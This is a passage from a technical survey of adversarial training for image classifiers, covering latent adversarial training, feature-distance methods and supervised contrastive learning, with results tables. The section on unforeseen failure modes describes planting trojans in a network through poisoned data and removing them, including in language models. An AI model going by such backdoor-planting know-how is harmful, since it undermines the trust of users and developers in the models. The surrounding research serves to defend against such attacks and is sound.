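Feature matching perturbs the input image. An attack finds a perturbed image x′ within the usual pixel budget, and the method measures the distance between h(x) and h(x′), usually as a penalty that training reduces. Adversarial logit pairing does the same with class scores. An attacker could submit any such x′, whereas in latent adversarial training the perturbed activations h(x) + δ may not correspond to any image.

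### Fragile layers inside robust networks

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, took networks trained with PGD and attacked them from the inside, running PGD on the activations of one layer at a time. They set each layer's budget in proportion to the shift that an ordinary input attack causes there:

r ∝ average over test pictures of ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, in the l-infinity norm.

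The networks were less accurate under these internal attacks than under attacks on the input. Accuracy generally fell as the attacked layer got deeper, then recovered somewhat in the last few layers.

This doesn't yet show a defect, because a network can be robust even when g is sensitive to changes that h never produces. If neither h nor g stretches distances much, then f doesn't either, but Kumari and colleagues point out that the converse is false. The case for repairing the hidden layers depends on whether doing so makes the whole network harder to fool.

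To test this, they fine-tuned the trained networks on a weighted sum of two losses, one under a PGD attack on the input image and the other, the latent loss, under a PGD attack on a chosen layer. On CIFAR-10, the latent loss had 80% of the weight and fine-tuning lasted two epochs. One control continued ordinary adversarial training, and another received Gaussian noise in the hidden layer instead of an adversarial perturbation. The table gives accuracy under 100-step PGD, with a maximum perturbation of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets. Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broader classes.

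| Dataset | Continued adversarial training | Gaussian noise in the layer | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19% | 46.41% | 53.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21% | 21.86% | 26.41% |
| SVHN | 53.52% | 53.96% | 59.97% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.04% | 17.32% | 20.11% |
| MNIST | 92.92% | 92.16% | 93.31% |

Clean accuracy rose by about half a point on the two CIFAR datasets and fell by two points on Restricted ImageNet. The controls rule out the possibility that the networks just needed more training or that any disturbance in the layer would have helped. The latent search also has to be thorough, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack reached only 48.83% when a single FGSM step replaced PGD in the hidden layer.

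Part of the gain remains under a stronger attack. Using Auto-PGD with the ratio objective, aimed at each wrong class in turn, Croce and Hein measured 49.15% accuracy for the CIFAR-10 network of Kumari and colleagues and 44.28% for that of Mądry and colleagues. The difference is just under five points, compared with almost seven in the original comparison. In the same test, a network that Rice and colleagues had trained with early stopping kept 53.43%, though its clean accuracy was 85.34%, compared with 87.80% for the network of Kumari and colleagues. The networks may differ in size, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods. Stopping earlier might still have brought some of the same benefit, and the controls can't settle this because they all start from the same trained network.

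### Perturbing several layers in one step

Fine-tuning of this kind adds to the cost of PGD training. Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, used hidden layers to make training cheaper. Their method, SLAT, tries to prevent the collapse of single-step training. Each update has three stages:

1. Run the picture forward and the loss gradient backward once. The backward pass yields the gradient at every hidden layer on its way to the pixels, so the latent gradients cost nothing extra.
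2. In the input and two chosen hidden layers, set the perturbation to η · sign(∇L), with the gradient taken at that layer.
3. Run the picture forward again, adding each perturbation as the signal reaches its layer, and update the weights on the resulting loss.

To first order, the perturbations raise the loss by the sum over the layers of η‖∇L‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ sums the gradient's absolute entries. Lowering the perturbed loss therefore also reduces the gradients at the hidden layers. Park and Lee argue that this makes the loss more nearly linear, which FGSM needs to find a useful perturbation. Their derivation replaces the matrix of second derivatives with the product of the gradient with itself. That is a strong assumption, since a function can have zero gradient and still curve sharply, as x² does at zero. Their measurements support the conclusion better. The trained network had smaller gradients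 at the perturbed layers, and its loss was almost linear in the attack direction.

They trained every method on a WideResNet-28-10 with the same optimisation settings and budget, 8/255. For CIFAR-10 they report:

| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 84.86% | 48.65% | 383 min |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 82.88% | 46.22% | 298 min |
| SLAT | 85.91% | 44.62% | 105 min |
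| FGSM with a random start | 90.76% | 0.44% | 100 min |
| FGSM | 87.42% | 0.00% | 101 min |

SLAT prevented the collapse with almost no more computation than FGSM, but it remained four points below PGD. On CIFAR-100 it was three points below, at 23.02% against 26.00%. Later methods suggest that preventing the collapse doesn't require hidden perturbations. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 22.68% for N-FGSM, which perturbs only the input, and 23.78% for ten-step PGD on the same dataset with a smaller network. At a budget of 32/255, however, N-FGSM collapsed to zero.

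SLAT's robustness depended heavily on which layers were perturbed. With perturbations in the input and two early blocks, accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.62%. Moving the hidden perturbations to two deeper blocks reduced it to 0.00%, and using all four blocks gave 43.58% but lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points. *DeepDefense* (2025), which trains a network so that the loss gradient at a layer aligns with that layer's features, also worked best in the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network and helped less in deeper ones. Kumari and colleagues, however, got their best CIFAR-10 result from a fairly deep layer.

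### Attacks and triggers that training never showed

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) aimed instead to remove failures that a developer doesn't know about. They perturbed activations, which seemed promising because a network represents concepts there in a more compressed form than in pixels. A latent perturbation might trigger a failure even if nobody can find an image that triggers it.

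Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network for ImageNet, by fine-tuning it on poisoned data. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes the network output a particular wrong class whenever a trigger appears. Four of the triggers were patches of 64 × 64 pixels, and four were natural features that already occurred in some of the pictures. The researchers then fine-tuned the network for one epoch on clean ImageNet data in three ways: with PGD on the pixels, with PGD on the activations just before the final pooling layer, and with random perturbations of those activations that had the same norm as the adversarial ones.

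They tested each version on clean pictures, pictures with the triggers, and pictures altered by 18 attacks from an existing collection. They left out FGSM and PGD so that no method would be tested on an attack used to train it. For each method they varied the budget and saved several checkpoints, then plotted the best robustness achieved at each level of clean accuracy.

In all three comparisons, every checkpoint on this frontier came from latent adversarial training. This method improved the area under the frontier by 68% more than pixel-based training did for both the unfamiliar attacks and the patch trojans, and by 1.5% more for the natural-feature trojans. Random perturbations never reached the frontier, so the adversarial search mattered. Most checkpoints from pixel-based training were less robust to the unfamiliar attacks than the network had been before that training, although the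 attack collection's creators had found that such training could help.

The percentages compare areas, not points of accuracy. One epoch is also very little adversarial training. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and chose one that gave good clean and robust performance, and pixel-based training has no such setting to tune. The experiment supports brief training with latent perturbations as a way to reduce unfamiliar failures. It doesn't show how accurate the model is within an l-infinity budget, because the test excluded the attacks that measure this.

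The advantage was less consistent in language models. It shrank to about 1% in a text classification task, and in one text generation experiment, perturbing the word embeddings removed trojans better than perturbing a deeper layer. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) trains a language model to resist latent perturbations that push it towards agreeing with undesirable statements.

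### What a latent budget means

A pixel budget of 8/255 allows the same set of pictures for every network, but a latent budget depends on the scale of the network's activations, which is arbitrary. Suppose a layer's units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. If we multiply that layer's weights and biases by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10, the network gives the same scores for every picture, so its robustness is unchanged. But the layer's activations are ten times as large, so a latent perturbation of length r has only a tenth of its former effect.

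The same budget can therefore be severe in one network and negligible in another. Training could also lower the latent adversarial loss simply by enlarging the activations, without making the network any harder to fool. Normalisation layers and penalties on large weights may limit this effect, but a fixed r alone does not prevent it.

The three studies set the budget differently. Kumari and colleagues base it on the average shift that an input attack causes in the layer, so it adjusts to rescaling because that shift grows in proportion to the activations. However, some pictures shift further than the average, and the budget depends on the attack used to measure the shift. Park and Lee used 8/255 in every layer and report that tuning it layer by layer seemed unnecessary. In a hidden layer, 8/255 does not correspond to eight steps of pixel intensity. Casper and colleagues also tried scaling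 the perturbation of each unit by the standard deviation of its activations, which would largely cancel the effect of rescaling. This made no clear difference to their results, and they acknowledge that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose on principle.

This also makes it hard to say which layer is best. SLAT failed in the deeper blocks, but a step of 8/255 may have been a poor size for the activations there. When Casper and colleagues compared layers in a text classifier, they set the budget as a proportion of the activations' norm to make the layers comparable. Without a rule like this, differences in results between layers partly reflect differences in budget.

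The latent ball also has the wrong shape, which rescaling can't fix. The pictures within 8/255 of x produce a usually irregular set of activations around h(x), while the latent budget allows every δ up to length r, including some that lead to activations that can't be produced. If a layer never outputs negative numbers, for example, no picture can produce an activation of −0.1. Casper and colleagues clip each activation to the range seen in the current batch, which removes the obvious cases, but a combination of individually plausible values may still be impossible. If r is too small in some direction, the ball also leaves out activations that an attacker can produce.

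Kumari and colleagues' Latent Attack finds a damaging change to the activations, then looks for a permitted change to the image that reproduces it, and repeats the two steps. On CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy to 47.46%, while ten-step PGD on the pixels reduced it to 47.41%. It beat PGD by 0.14 points on CIFAR-100 and by 1.74 points on MNIST. The advantage would probably be larger if an attacker could easily exploit the weaknesses of the hidden layers. Either most of the damaging activations cannot be produced by any permitted image, or the search for such images works badly.

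A latent budget can be tied to pixels if h is known to stretch distances by at most a factor of K. The latent ball of radius Kε then contains everything that a pixel change of size ε can produce, so a decision that is stable throughout the ball is also stable under those pixel changes. None of the three methods establishes such a bound. Latent adversarial training is therefore a form of regularisation, and its effect on pixel robustness has to be measured with attacks on the pixels.

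### Scattering the features of a batch

Feature matching keeps its perturbations within the pixel budget, so the question of reachability doesn't arise. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, use feature distance to generate the attack. They wanted to avoid label leaking, where a perturbation computed from the correct label reveals that label and the network learns to classify the perturbation instead of the picture.

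Their attack ignores the labels and treats a batch of n pictures as a whole. The cost of matching clean picture i with perturbed picture j is one minus the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors, cᵢⱼ. The distance between the two batches is

D = min over T of Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼcᵢⱼ,

where T spreads a weight of 1/n from each clean picture over the perturbed ones, and each perturbed picture receives 1/n in total. This is an optimal transport distance, the lowest cost of moving one set of points onto another. The attack takes one signed gradient step on the pixels to increase D. Training then minimises ordinary cross-entropy on the perturbed pictures, with their labels. Unlike most feature matching, the method has no explicit penalty on the distance; D only chooses the training pictures.

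On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Zhang and Wang report 90.0% clean accuracy and 70.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 85.7% and 44.9% for their PGD-trained baseline. When they matched each clean image only with its own perturbed copy, accuracy under PGD fell to 57.5%. By this measure, the transport matching accounts for about half of the 25.6-point lead over the baseline.

There is reason to doubt these scores. Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% on this dataset only in 2023, using a diffusion model, while feature scattering used one attack step and the standard training images. The results also depend heavily on the attack. Replacing cross-entropy with the Carlini-Wagner objective lowered the 70.5% to 62.4%, but changed the baseline by less than a point. On SVHN, increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy from 62.9% to 52.0%. Both drops are signs of gradient masking,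 in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradients become less useful for finding them.

Zhang and Wang respond to this concern by testing their network on perturbations computed on other networks, where its accuracy was at least 79.8%. Such transferred attacks are usually weaker than direct ones, so high accuracy against them is little evidence of robustness. The network's lowest accuracy under white-box attack on CIFAR-10 was 60.6%. Its accuracy under the strongest possible attack can be no higher than that and is probably well below it.

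### Pulling perturbed features towards clean ones

Waseda and colleagues put the distance into the training loss. Their method, AR-AT, short for asymmetric representation-regularized adversarial training, starts from

α · CE(f(x′), y) + β · CE(f(x), y) + γ · D(z, z′),

where CE is cross-entropy, z and z′ are the features of the clean and perturbed pictures, and D is cosine distance. An ordinary PGD attack on cross-entropy generates x′. Cosine distance ignores the length of the feature vectors, so enlarging all the features brings no advantage here.

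The distance term has a trivial solution, because a network that gives every picture the same features has a distance of zero but can't classify anything. The actual network didn't go that far, but the cosine similarity between its clean and perturbed features reached 0.9985, and a plot showed the classes poorly separated. Waseda and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the classification losses and the distance term. They found that the gradients of the two pointed in opposing directions for over 40% of the parameters.

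That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because two unrelated gradients would oppose each other about half the time. A more informative experiment separates the two effects of minimising the distance term. It moves the perturbed features towards the clean ones, which removes the effect of the attack, and it moves the clean features towards the perturbed ones, which damages them. Waseda and colleagues found that the conflict became strong when they kept only the second effect. It largely disappeared when they kept only the first, using a stop-gradient that treats z as a constant in the distance term.

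Removing the conflict did not reliably improve the classifier. They also had to change batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales features using the mean and spread of the current batch. Clean and perturbed pictures have different statistics, and a shared layer fits neither well. AR-AT gives each its own normalisation layers in training and keeps only those for perturbed pictures afterwards. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two changes had these effects:

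| Version | Clean | AutoAttack | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance penalty | 82.93% | 46.50% | 0.06 |
| With stop-gradient | 82.47% | 45.21% | 0.68 |
| With separate normalisation | 84.35% | 47.96% | 0.14 |
| With both | 85.51% | 49.30% | 0.59 |

The stop-gradient alone produced the highest gradient similarity and the lowest accuracy on both measures. Separate normalisation improved both accuracies while hardly changing the similarity. Gradient conflict alone doesn't explain most of the improvement, though it may be real. Normalisation also mattered in another test. When Waseda and colleagues switched a trained network to the normalisation layers for clean images, leaving all other weights unchanged, clean accuracy rose from 87.93% to 92.84% and accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 52.13% to 1.98%.

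The complete method adds a small network that predicts the clean features from the perturbed ones, and it applies the penalty at several late layers. On the ResNet-18, it reached 87.82% clean accuracy, 6.6 points above TRADES, and 49.02% under AutoAttack, half a point above. On the WideResNet-34-10, without weight averaging, it was again 6.6 points ahead on clean images but one point behind under attack. Its main benefit is therefore clean accuracy. The comparison with plain adversarial training overstates the method's advantage, because that baseline scored only 42.42% under AutoAttack on the ResNet-18. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports 46.95% for ten-step PGD training at the same budget, on a close variant of the network.

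Closer features don't necessarily make a network more robust. LBGAT, which matches predictions to those of a separate network, had the lowest feature similarity (0.9236) of the five finished methods that Waseda and colleagues measured, yet it was almost as accurate under AutoAttack as AR-AT. The plain distance penalty had the highest similarity of all and was more than two points less accurate than both. Robustness depends on whether the remaining shift moves the features across a class boundary, and the distance between two versions of one picture doesn't show where the other classes lie.

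*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a module that scales intermediate activations up and down during training. A ranking loss and a contrastive loss then use the amplified version, which degrades the prediction, as a negative example. The paper reports consistent gains across models, datasets and training strategies with negligible overhead.

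## Supervised contrastive learning without adversarial examples

Supervised contrastive learning compares a picture's features with those of every other picture in the batch, whereas feature matching compares them only with those of the picture's own perturbed copy. Training therefore takes account of where the other classes lie. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) proposed the method in *Supervised Contrastive Learning* as a more accurate replacement for cross-entropy, and did not test it against attacks. Other researchers then argued that a network with tight, well-separated classes should also be harder to fool. Robustness would then take much less computation, because training would need no adversarial examples.

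### The loss and the two training stages

Khosla and colleagues take a batch of N pictures and make two randomly altered views of each, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, which gives 2N views. The feature extractor turns each view into a feature vector r, and a small network called the projection head turns r into a vector z with only 128 entries. Both vectors are scaled to length 1, so the dot product of two z vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

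For a single view i, called the anchor, the loss is

Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) · Σ over p in P(i) of log[ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σ over a in A(i) of exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) ].

- P(i) is the set of positives, meaning all other views in the batch with the anchor's label, and |P(i)| is their number.
- A(i) is the set of all views except the anchor. It contains the positives and the negatives, which are the views with other labels.
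- τ is the temperature, which Khosla and colleagues set to 0.1. At that value, raising a cosine by 0.1 multiplies its exponential by e, or about 2.7.
- The fraction is a softmax probability. It is close to 1 only if the anchor is much closer to the positive p than to everything else in the batch.

The total loss is the sum over all anchors. The average over positives is outside the logarithm. Moving it inside lowered ImageNet accuracy from 78.7% to 67.4%.

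The loss extends an earlier self-supervised loss, which SimCLR and similar methods use to train on unlabelled pictures. In the self-supervised loss, the anchor's only positive is the other view of the same picture. Every other view counts as a negative, including views of other pictures from the anchor's class, which are called false negatives.

Training a classifier takes two stages:

1. Train the extractor and the projection head together on the contrastive loss. Khosla and colleagues did this for 350 epochs with a ResNet-50.
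2. Discard the projection head, freeze the extractor, and fit a linear head to r with cross-entropy. Ten epochs can be enough.

The finished classifier is the same size as an ordinary one. On a ResNet-50, the method raised clean accuracy from 95.0% to 96.0% on CIFAR-10, from 75.3% to 76.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 78.2% to 78.7% on ImageNet. But the contrastive loss acts on z, while the final classifier takes r as input, so the loss does not require the classes to be as tightly clustered in r as in z.

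### A perturbation that training does not look for

Suppose an anchor has one positive, at a cosine of 0.9, and two negatives, each at a cosine of 0.1. With τ = 0.1, the loss is

−log[ e⁹ / (e⁹ + e¹ + e¹) ] ≈ 0.0007.

This is almost zero, so training has very little left to correct. Now suppose that a small change to the anchor's pixels moves its cosine with the positive to 0.5 and its cosines with the negatives to 0.6 and 0.1. The loss becomes

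−log[ e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁶ + e¹) ] ≈ 1.32,

about 2,000 times as large. The anchor is now closer to a picture of another class than to one of its own.

Khosla and colleagues point out that the loss automatically concentrates on hard cases. In the gradient, each negative pushes the anchor away in proportion to its share of the denominator. That share is about 0.03% for each negative in the unperturbed example, and 73% for the nearer negative after the perturbation. The loss would therefore respond strongly to the perturbed picture if it appeared in a batch. But ordinary contrastive training never searches for such pictures, and its hard cases come only from random crops and colour changes. Adding an attack that searches for them would make it a form of adversarial training.

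### Why separated classes might resist attack

Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, argue that the self-supervised loss pushes all pictures apart, including those of the same class, and so spreads them roughly evenly over the sphere of feature vectors. Each class then covers a wide area, and many of its pictures lie so near a boundary with another class that a small perturbation can move them across it. The supervised loss doesn't push pictures of the same class apart, so each class can shrink to a compact cluster far from the others.

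The supervised contrastive network separated the CIFAR-10 classes more than the self-supervised one did. Its average distance between pictures of different classes was 1.98 times its average distance between pictures of the same class, compared with 1.19 times for the self-supervised network.

The third step is the weak one because Gupta and colleagues assume that deep classifiers are smooth enough for a large distance between features to require a large change in pixels. A network that doubles the distance between its classes but also doubles the effect of every small pixel change is no more robust. Determining whether contrastive training does better requires attacking the networks.

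### Cross-entropy and contrastive losses under the same attacks

Gupta and colleagues also ran the most useful of these tests. They trained a ResNet-50 for 1,000 epochs with each of the three losses, using almost the same data augmentation for each, and averaged the results over five runs. They used no adversarial examples in training. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The l1 norm in one row is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

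| Test | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, supervised contrastive | CIFAR-10, self-supervised | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, supervised contrastive | CIFAR-100, self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.4 | 95.5 | 92.7 | 74.9 | 76.3 | 68.9 |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 29.6 | 38.8 | 26.8 | 14.3 | 12.6 | 9.4 |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 20.1 | 31.8 | 13.4 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| PGD, l2, 0.1 | 31.2 | 34.2 | 20.9 | 23.1 | 21.9 | 13.7 |
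| PGD, l2, 0.25 | 15.7 | 18.4 | 8.3 | 11.5 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| PGD, l1, 8 | 16.5 | 20.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 13.4 | 6.8 |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 18.6 | 24.3 | 13.7 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 8.7 |

The self-supervised network came last in every test, as expected from the argument, but the comparison between the two supervised losses supports the argument less well. On CIFAR-10 the contrastive loss beat cross-entropy under all six attacks, but on CIFAR-100 it lost under five of them, despite its higher clean accuracy. If contrastive training made networks robust by separating their classes, it is hard to see why the advantage should disappear when there are more classes to separate.

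The advantage on CIFAR-10 is also smaller than the FGSM rows suggest. The supervised contrastive network's lead over cross-entropy was 9.2 points under FGSM at 8/255, but 5.7 under AutoAttack at 1/255. Its accuracy was 38.8% under FGSM and 24.3% under AutoAttack, despite AutoAttack's smaller budget, so a single long step is a bad way to find this network's adversarial examples.

The perturbation budget matters even more. At 2/255, AutoAttack reduced the supervised contrastive network's accuracy to 11.5%. At 8/255, both PGD and AutoAttack reduced a supervised network's accuracy to 0.0%. Gupta and colleagues don't specify the loss for that network, though its clean accuracy of 95.5% matches that of the contrastive network. *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025) also reports 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for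 a CIFAR-10 network with standard training. Waseda and colleagues got 42.42% at that budget with plain adversarial training on a smaller ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the contrastive loss therefore improves robustness only against perturbations far smaller than the usual ones.

Gupta and colleagues also changed the separation more directly, by modifying SimCLR to stop treating a picture as a negative once its features became very similar to the anchor's. Such a picture is probably a false negative, meaning that it belongs to the same class as the anchor. The change raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 from 13.7% to 19.3%, closing about half the gap to the supervised contrastive network. This supports the claim that false negatives are harmful. But two earlier methods for removing them gained only 1.0 and 1.4 points in the same test, even though their clean accuracy was higher, so removing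 false negatives doesn't reliably improve robustness by much.

### Labels or the contrastive loss?

Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *On the Role of Contrastive Representation Learning in Adversarial Robustness*, compared the same three losses, and combinations of them, on a ResNet-50. They trained each network for 200 epochs, far fewer than Gupta and colleagues did. The self-supervised network reached only 84.27% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.73% for cross-entropy and 93.56% for the supervised contrastive loss.

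They then attacked the whole classifier with 20-step PGD. The plots in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, a later presentation of the study, show that all the networks were vulnerable, even though the largest budget was only 4/255. The self-supervised network was the least robust. Adding either cross-entropy or the supervised contrastive loss to its training made it more robust.

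Labels therefore helped with both cross-entropy and the supervised contrastive loss. Both produced clearer class boundaries than self-supervised training in two-dimensional plots of the CIFAR-10 features. If this separation makes a network robust, cross-entropy already provides much of it, and a supervised contrastive loss can add less than a comparison with SimCLR suggests.

Ghofrani and colleagues also tried an attack that raises the contrastive loss and ignores the linear head. On CIFAR-10, 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255 reduced accuracy to 30.3% for the supervised contrastive network and 19.58% for the self-supervised one. At 16/255, accuracy fell to 10.06% and 7.19%, so even the supervised network was only about as accurate as random guessing among ten classes. Its advantage partly reflects its higher accuracy on clean images. The attack is also probably weak, because it doesn't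 target the final classification. AutoAttack with a budget of only 1/255 reduced the accuracy of Gupta and colleagues' supervised contrastive network to below 30.3%.

Their measurements of the hidden layers fit the worked example above. In each layer, they compared the activations for clean and attacked pictures using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similar two sets of activations are. After standard training, the two sets differed strongly, especially in the last layers, whichever loss they had used. The supervised contrastive loss had arranged the clean pictures well but had not kept the attacked ones near them.

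### Class distances on a wider set of networks

A broader test did not reproduce the ranking of self-supervised below supervised training. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (ICCV 2025), Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy attacked seven published self-supervised networks and one supervised network, all ResNet-50s, on ImageNet. None of the eight used the supervised contrastive loss, so the study bears on the argument from separation but not on supervised contrastive learning itself.

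The score was average accuracy over many attacks. Some attacks compute a new perturbation for each picture, and others use one "universal" perturbation for all pictures. The supervised network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 34.5% under attack. MoCoV3, a contrastive self-supervised network, did best, falling from 74.6% to 40.5%. Three others also scored higher than the supervised network, while DINO, SwAV and SimCLR scored slightly lower, at 34.2%, 32.6% and 32.1%.

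These averages are weak evidence of worst-case robustness. The attacks in the supplement to *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* include PGD, FGSM and several FGSM variants designed to transfer between networks. Withstanding a weak attack raises a network's average but not its AutoAttack score. When Gupta and colleagues ran 40-step PGD on ImageNet networks at a budget of only 1/255, the supervised ResNet-50 kept 0.65% and the best self-supervised network kept 1.89%.

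The measurements of Çağatan and colleagues agree quite well with those of Gupta and colleagues where the two overlap, although Çağatan and colleagues present their findings as contradicting the earlier study. Under FGSM on ImageNet, both studies report 24.3% for SimCLR and 39.4% for BYOL, a method that uses no negatives. The supervised network scored 38.8% in one study and 38.2% in the other. The studies' conclusions differ mainly because the newer one includes more networks and more kinds of attack.

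The added networks complicate the argument, because they show that the loss alone evidently doesn't determine robustness. MoCoV3 and SimCLR use the same type of loss, which pushes all pictures apart, yet MoCoV3 lost 46% of its clean accuracy and SimCLR 53%. Çağatan and colleagues attribute the difference to MoCoV3's additional prediction head and its slowly updated second copy of the extractor. This explanation remains a guess, because the published networks also differ in batch size and augmentation.

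More directly, they measured the distances between and within classes for CIFAR-10 features and found no meaningful correlation with robustness. This is evidence against the third step of the argument, though only from eight networks and mostly under FGSM. They predicted lost accuracy better by dividing the average change in the direction of the class scores under attack by the average change in the direction of the features. With a linear head on a frozen extractor, which is also how the supervised contrastive procedure ends, this ratio accounted for between 56% and 85% of the variation in lost accuracy, depending on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, SwAV had a ratio of 3.1 and lost 79% of its accuracy, while SimCLR had a ratio of 1.5 and lost 58%. The relationship was much weaker when they fine-tuned the whole network.

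### A claim that rests on FGSM

Wang, Nayyem and Rakin (2024) make the strongest claim for the approach in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Through Supervised Contrastive Learning*. They propose it as an efficient way to obtain robust features without adversarial training, and conclude that their experiments confirm that it works. They test a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, using FGSM as the only attack.

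The first of three versions trains on an equal mixture of cross-entropy and the supervised contrastive loss. The second, called refined, starts from a network already trained with cross-entropy and continues training it on the mixture. The third replaces the contrastive loss with one based on fixed margins, which penalises any same-class pair with a cosine below 0.5 and any different-class pair with one above 0.1.

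| Version | FGSM ε | Cross-entropy baseline | With contrastive or margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, no data augmentation | 0.01 | 19.7% | 20.4% |
| Refined | 0.01 | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| Refined | 0.03 | 8.2% | 7.1% |
| Margin loss | 0.02 | 12.0% | 12.6% |

The two reported gains are 0.7 and 0.6 points. With 10,000 test pictures, an accuracy near 20% has a standard error of about 0.4 points from the choice of pictures alone, and variation between training runs adds to that. The two baselines at ε = 0.01 differ by half a point. Differences this small could easily be noise. The refined version also lost more at ε = 0.03 than either of the others gained.

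The budget is also small, though its exact size is uncertain. Wang, Nayyem and Rakin scale pixel values to the range from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.01 corresponds to about 1.3/255 if it refers to that range, or about 2.6/255 if it refers to the usual range from 0 to 1. The best network kept about 20% accuracy under FGSM, the weakest of the standard attacks. The PGD-trained network in Park and Lee's comparison kept 26.00% on the same dataset under AutoAttack at 8/255, though with a larger architecture. Since FGSM overstated the robustness of contrastive networks in the experiments of Gupta and colleagues, a PGD or AutoAttack test would be needed before even the small gains could count as robustness.

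### Noise and blur

Supervised contrastive learning measurably improves robustness to ordinary image damage. ImageNet-C is a version of the ImageNet test set with noise, blur, compression and other corruptions at several strengths. Results are usually reported as mean corruption error, scaled so that AlexNet, an early network, scores 100. Khosla and colleagues found that replacing cross-entropy with their loss lowered this error from 68.6 to 67.2 for a ResNet-50 and from 52.4 to 50.6 for a ResNet-200, much less than the reduction of about 16 points from using the deeper network.

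Papers often call resistance to these corruptions robustness too, but the corruptions are not chosen to fool the network being tested. They are also usually far larger than adversarial perturbations and easy to see.

Corruption scores also depend on which alterations the training images included. Gupta and colleagues tested published ImageNet networks on 15 kinds of corruption and found that SimCLR's relative loss of accuracy was on average 33% greater than that of a supervised network. Changes in brightness and contrast, which SimCLR's training augmentations included, were among the few corruptions that hurt it little.

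## Contrastive losses on adversarial examples

In the worked example above, a small perturbation raised the supervised contrastive loss about 2,000-fold, but ordinary contrastive training doesn't include a search for such perturbations. Several methods therefore run an attack during training and apply the contrastive loss to the perturbed pictures. The attack adds the computation that contrastive training was attractive for avoiding, so the fair comparison is with plain adversarial training and TRADES, which also train on adversarial examples.

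### Joining the loss to an attack

Designing such a method starts with choosing the loss that the attack increases. PGD on cross-entropy searches for an image that the classification head misclassifies, while PGD on the contrastive loss searches for an image whose features are far from those of its own class and close to those of other classes. The contrastive attack doesn't use the head, so it can run before one exists, but it targets misclassification only indirectly. A method can also run attacks on several losses and train on all the resulting images, in the hope that they expose different weaknesses.

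The choice of positives and negatives affects the attack as well as the training. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) points out that the self-supervised loss treats other pictures of the anchor's class as negatives, so an attack can raise the loss by moving the anchor towards its own class, which does not harm a classifier. It also matters whether the comparison pictures are clean or perturbed. If they are all perturbed, an attack has just pushed each one away from its class, so they are a poor guide to where the anchor belongs.

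The contrastive loss can be used to pre-train the feature extractor, with the head trained in a separate stage, or it can be an extra term in ordinary adversarial training. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses it for pre-training without labels, in a method called AdvCL. *Understanding and Achieving Efficient Robustness with Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2021) adds it as an extra term. Park and colleagues try both approaches.

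| Method | Loss the attack raises | Positives and negatives | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, first version | Supervised contrastive | Clean pictures, sorted by label | Pre-training |
| Park and colleagues, second version | Supervised contrastive, and the TRADES divergence in a separate attack | Clean pictures, sorted by label | Added to TRADES |
| Bui and colleagues | Cross-entropy, or the TRADES divergence | Clean and perturbed pictures, sorted by label | Added to adversarial training |
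| Fan and colleagues | Self-supervised contrastive | Views of the same picture are positives, all others negatives | Pre-training |

### Adversarial Feature Alignment step by step

Adversarial Feature Alignment, or AFA, uses the supervised contrastive loss with two changes. The anchor is a perturbed view, and every picture it is compared with is clean. Writing L_clean for the ordinary supervised contrastive loss and L_AFA for the changed one, the objective is

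min over the extractor's weights of E[ L_clean + 2 · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L_AFA ].

The structure resembles TRADES, with one term for clean pictures and one for the worst perturbation. On CIFAR-10 the pre-training version goes as follows:

1. Take three views of each picture: the original and two random alterations of it.
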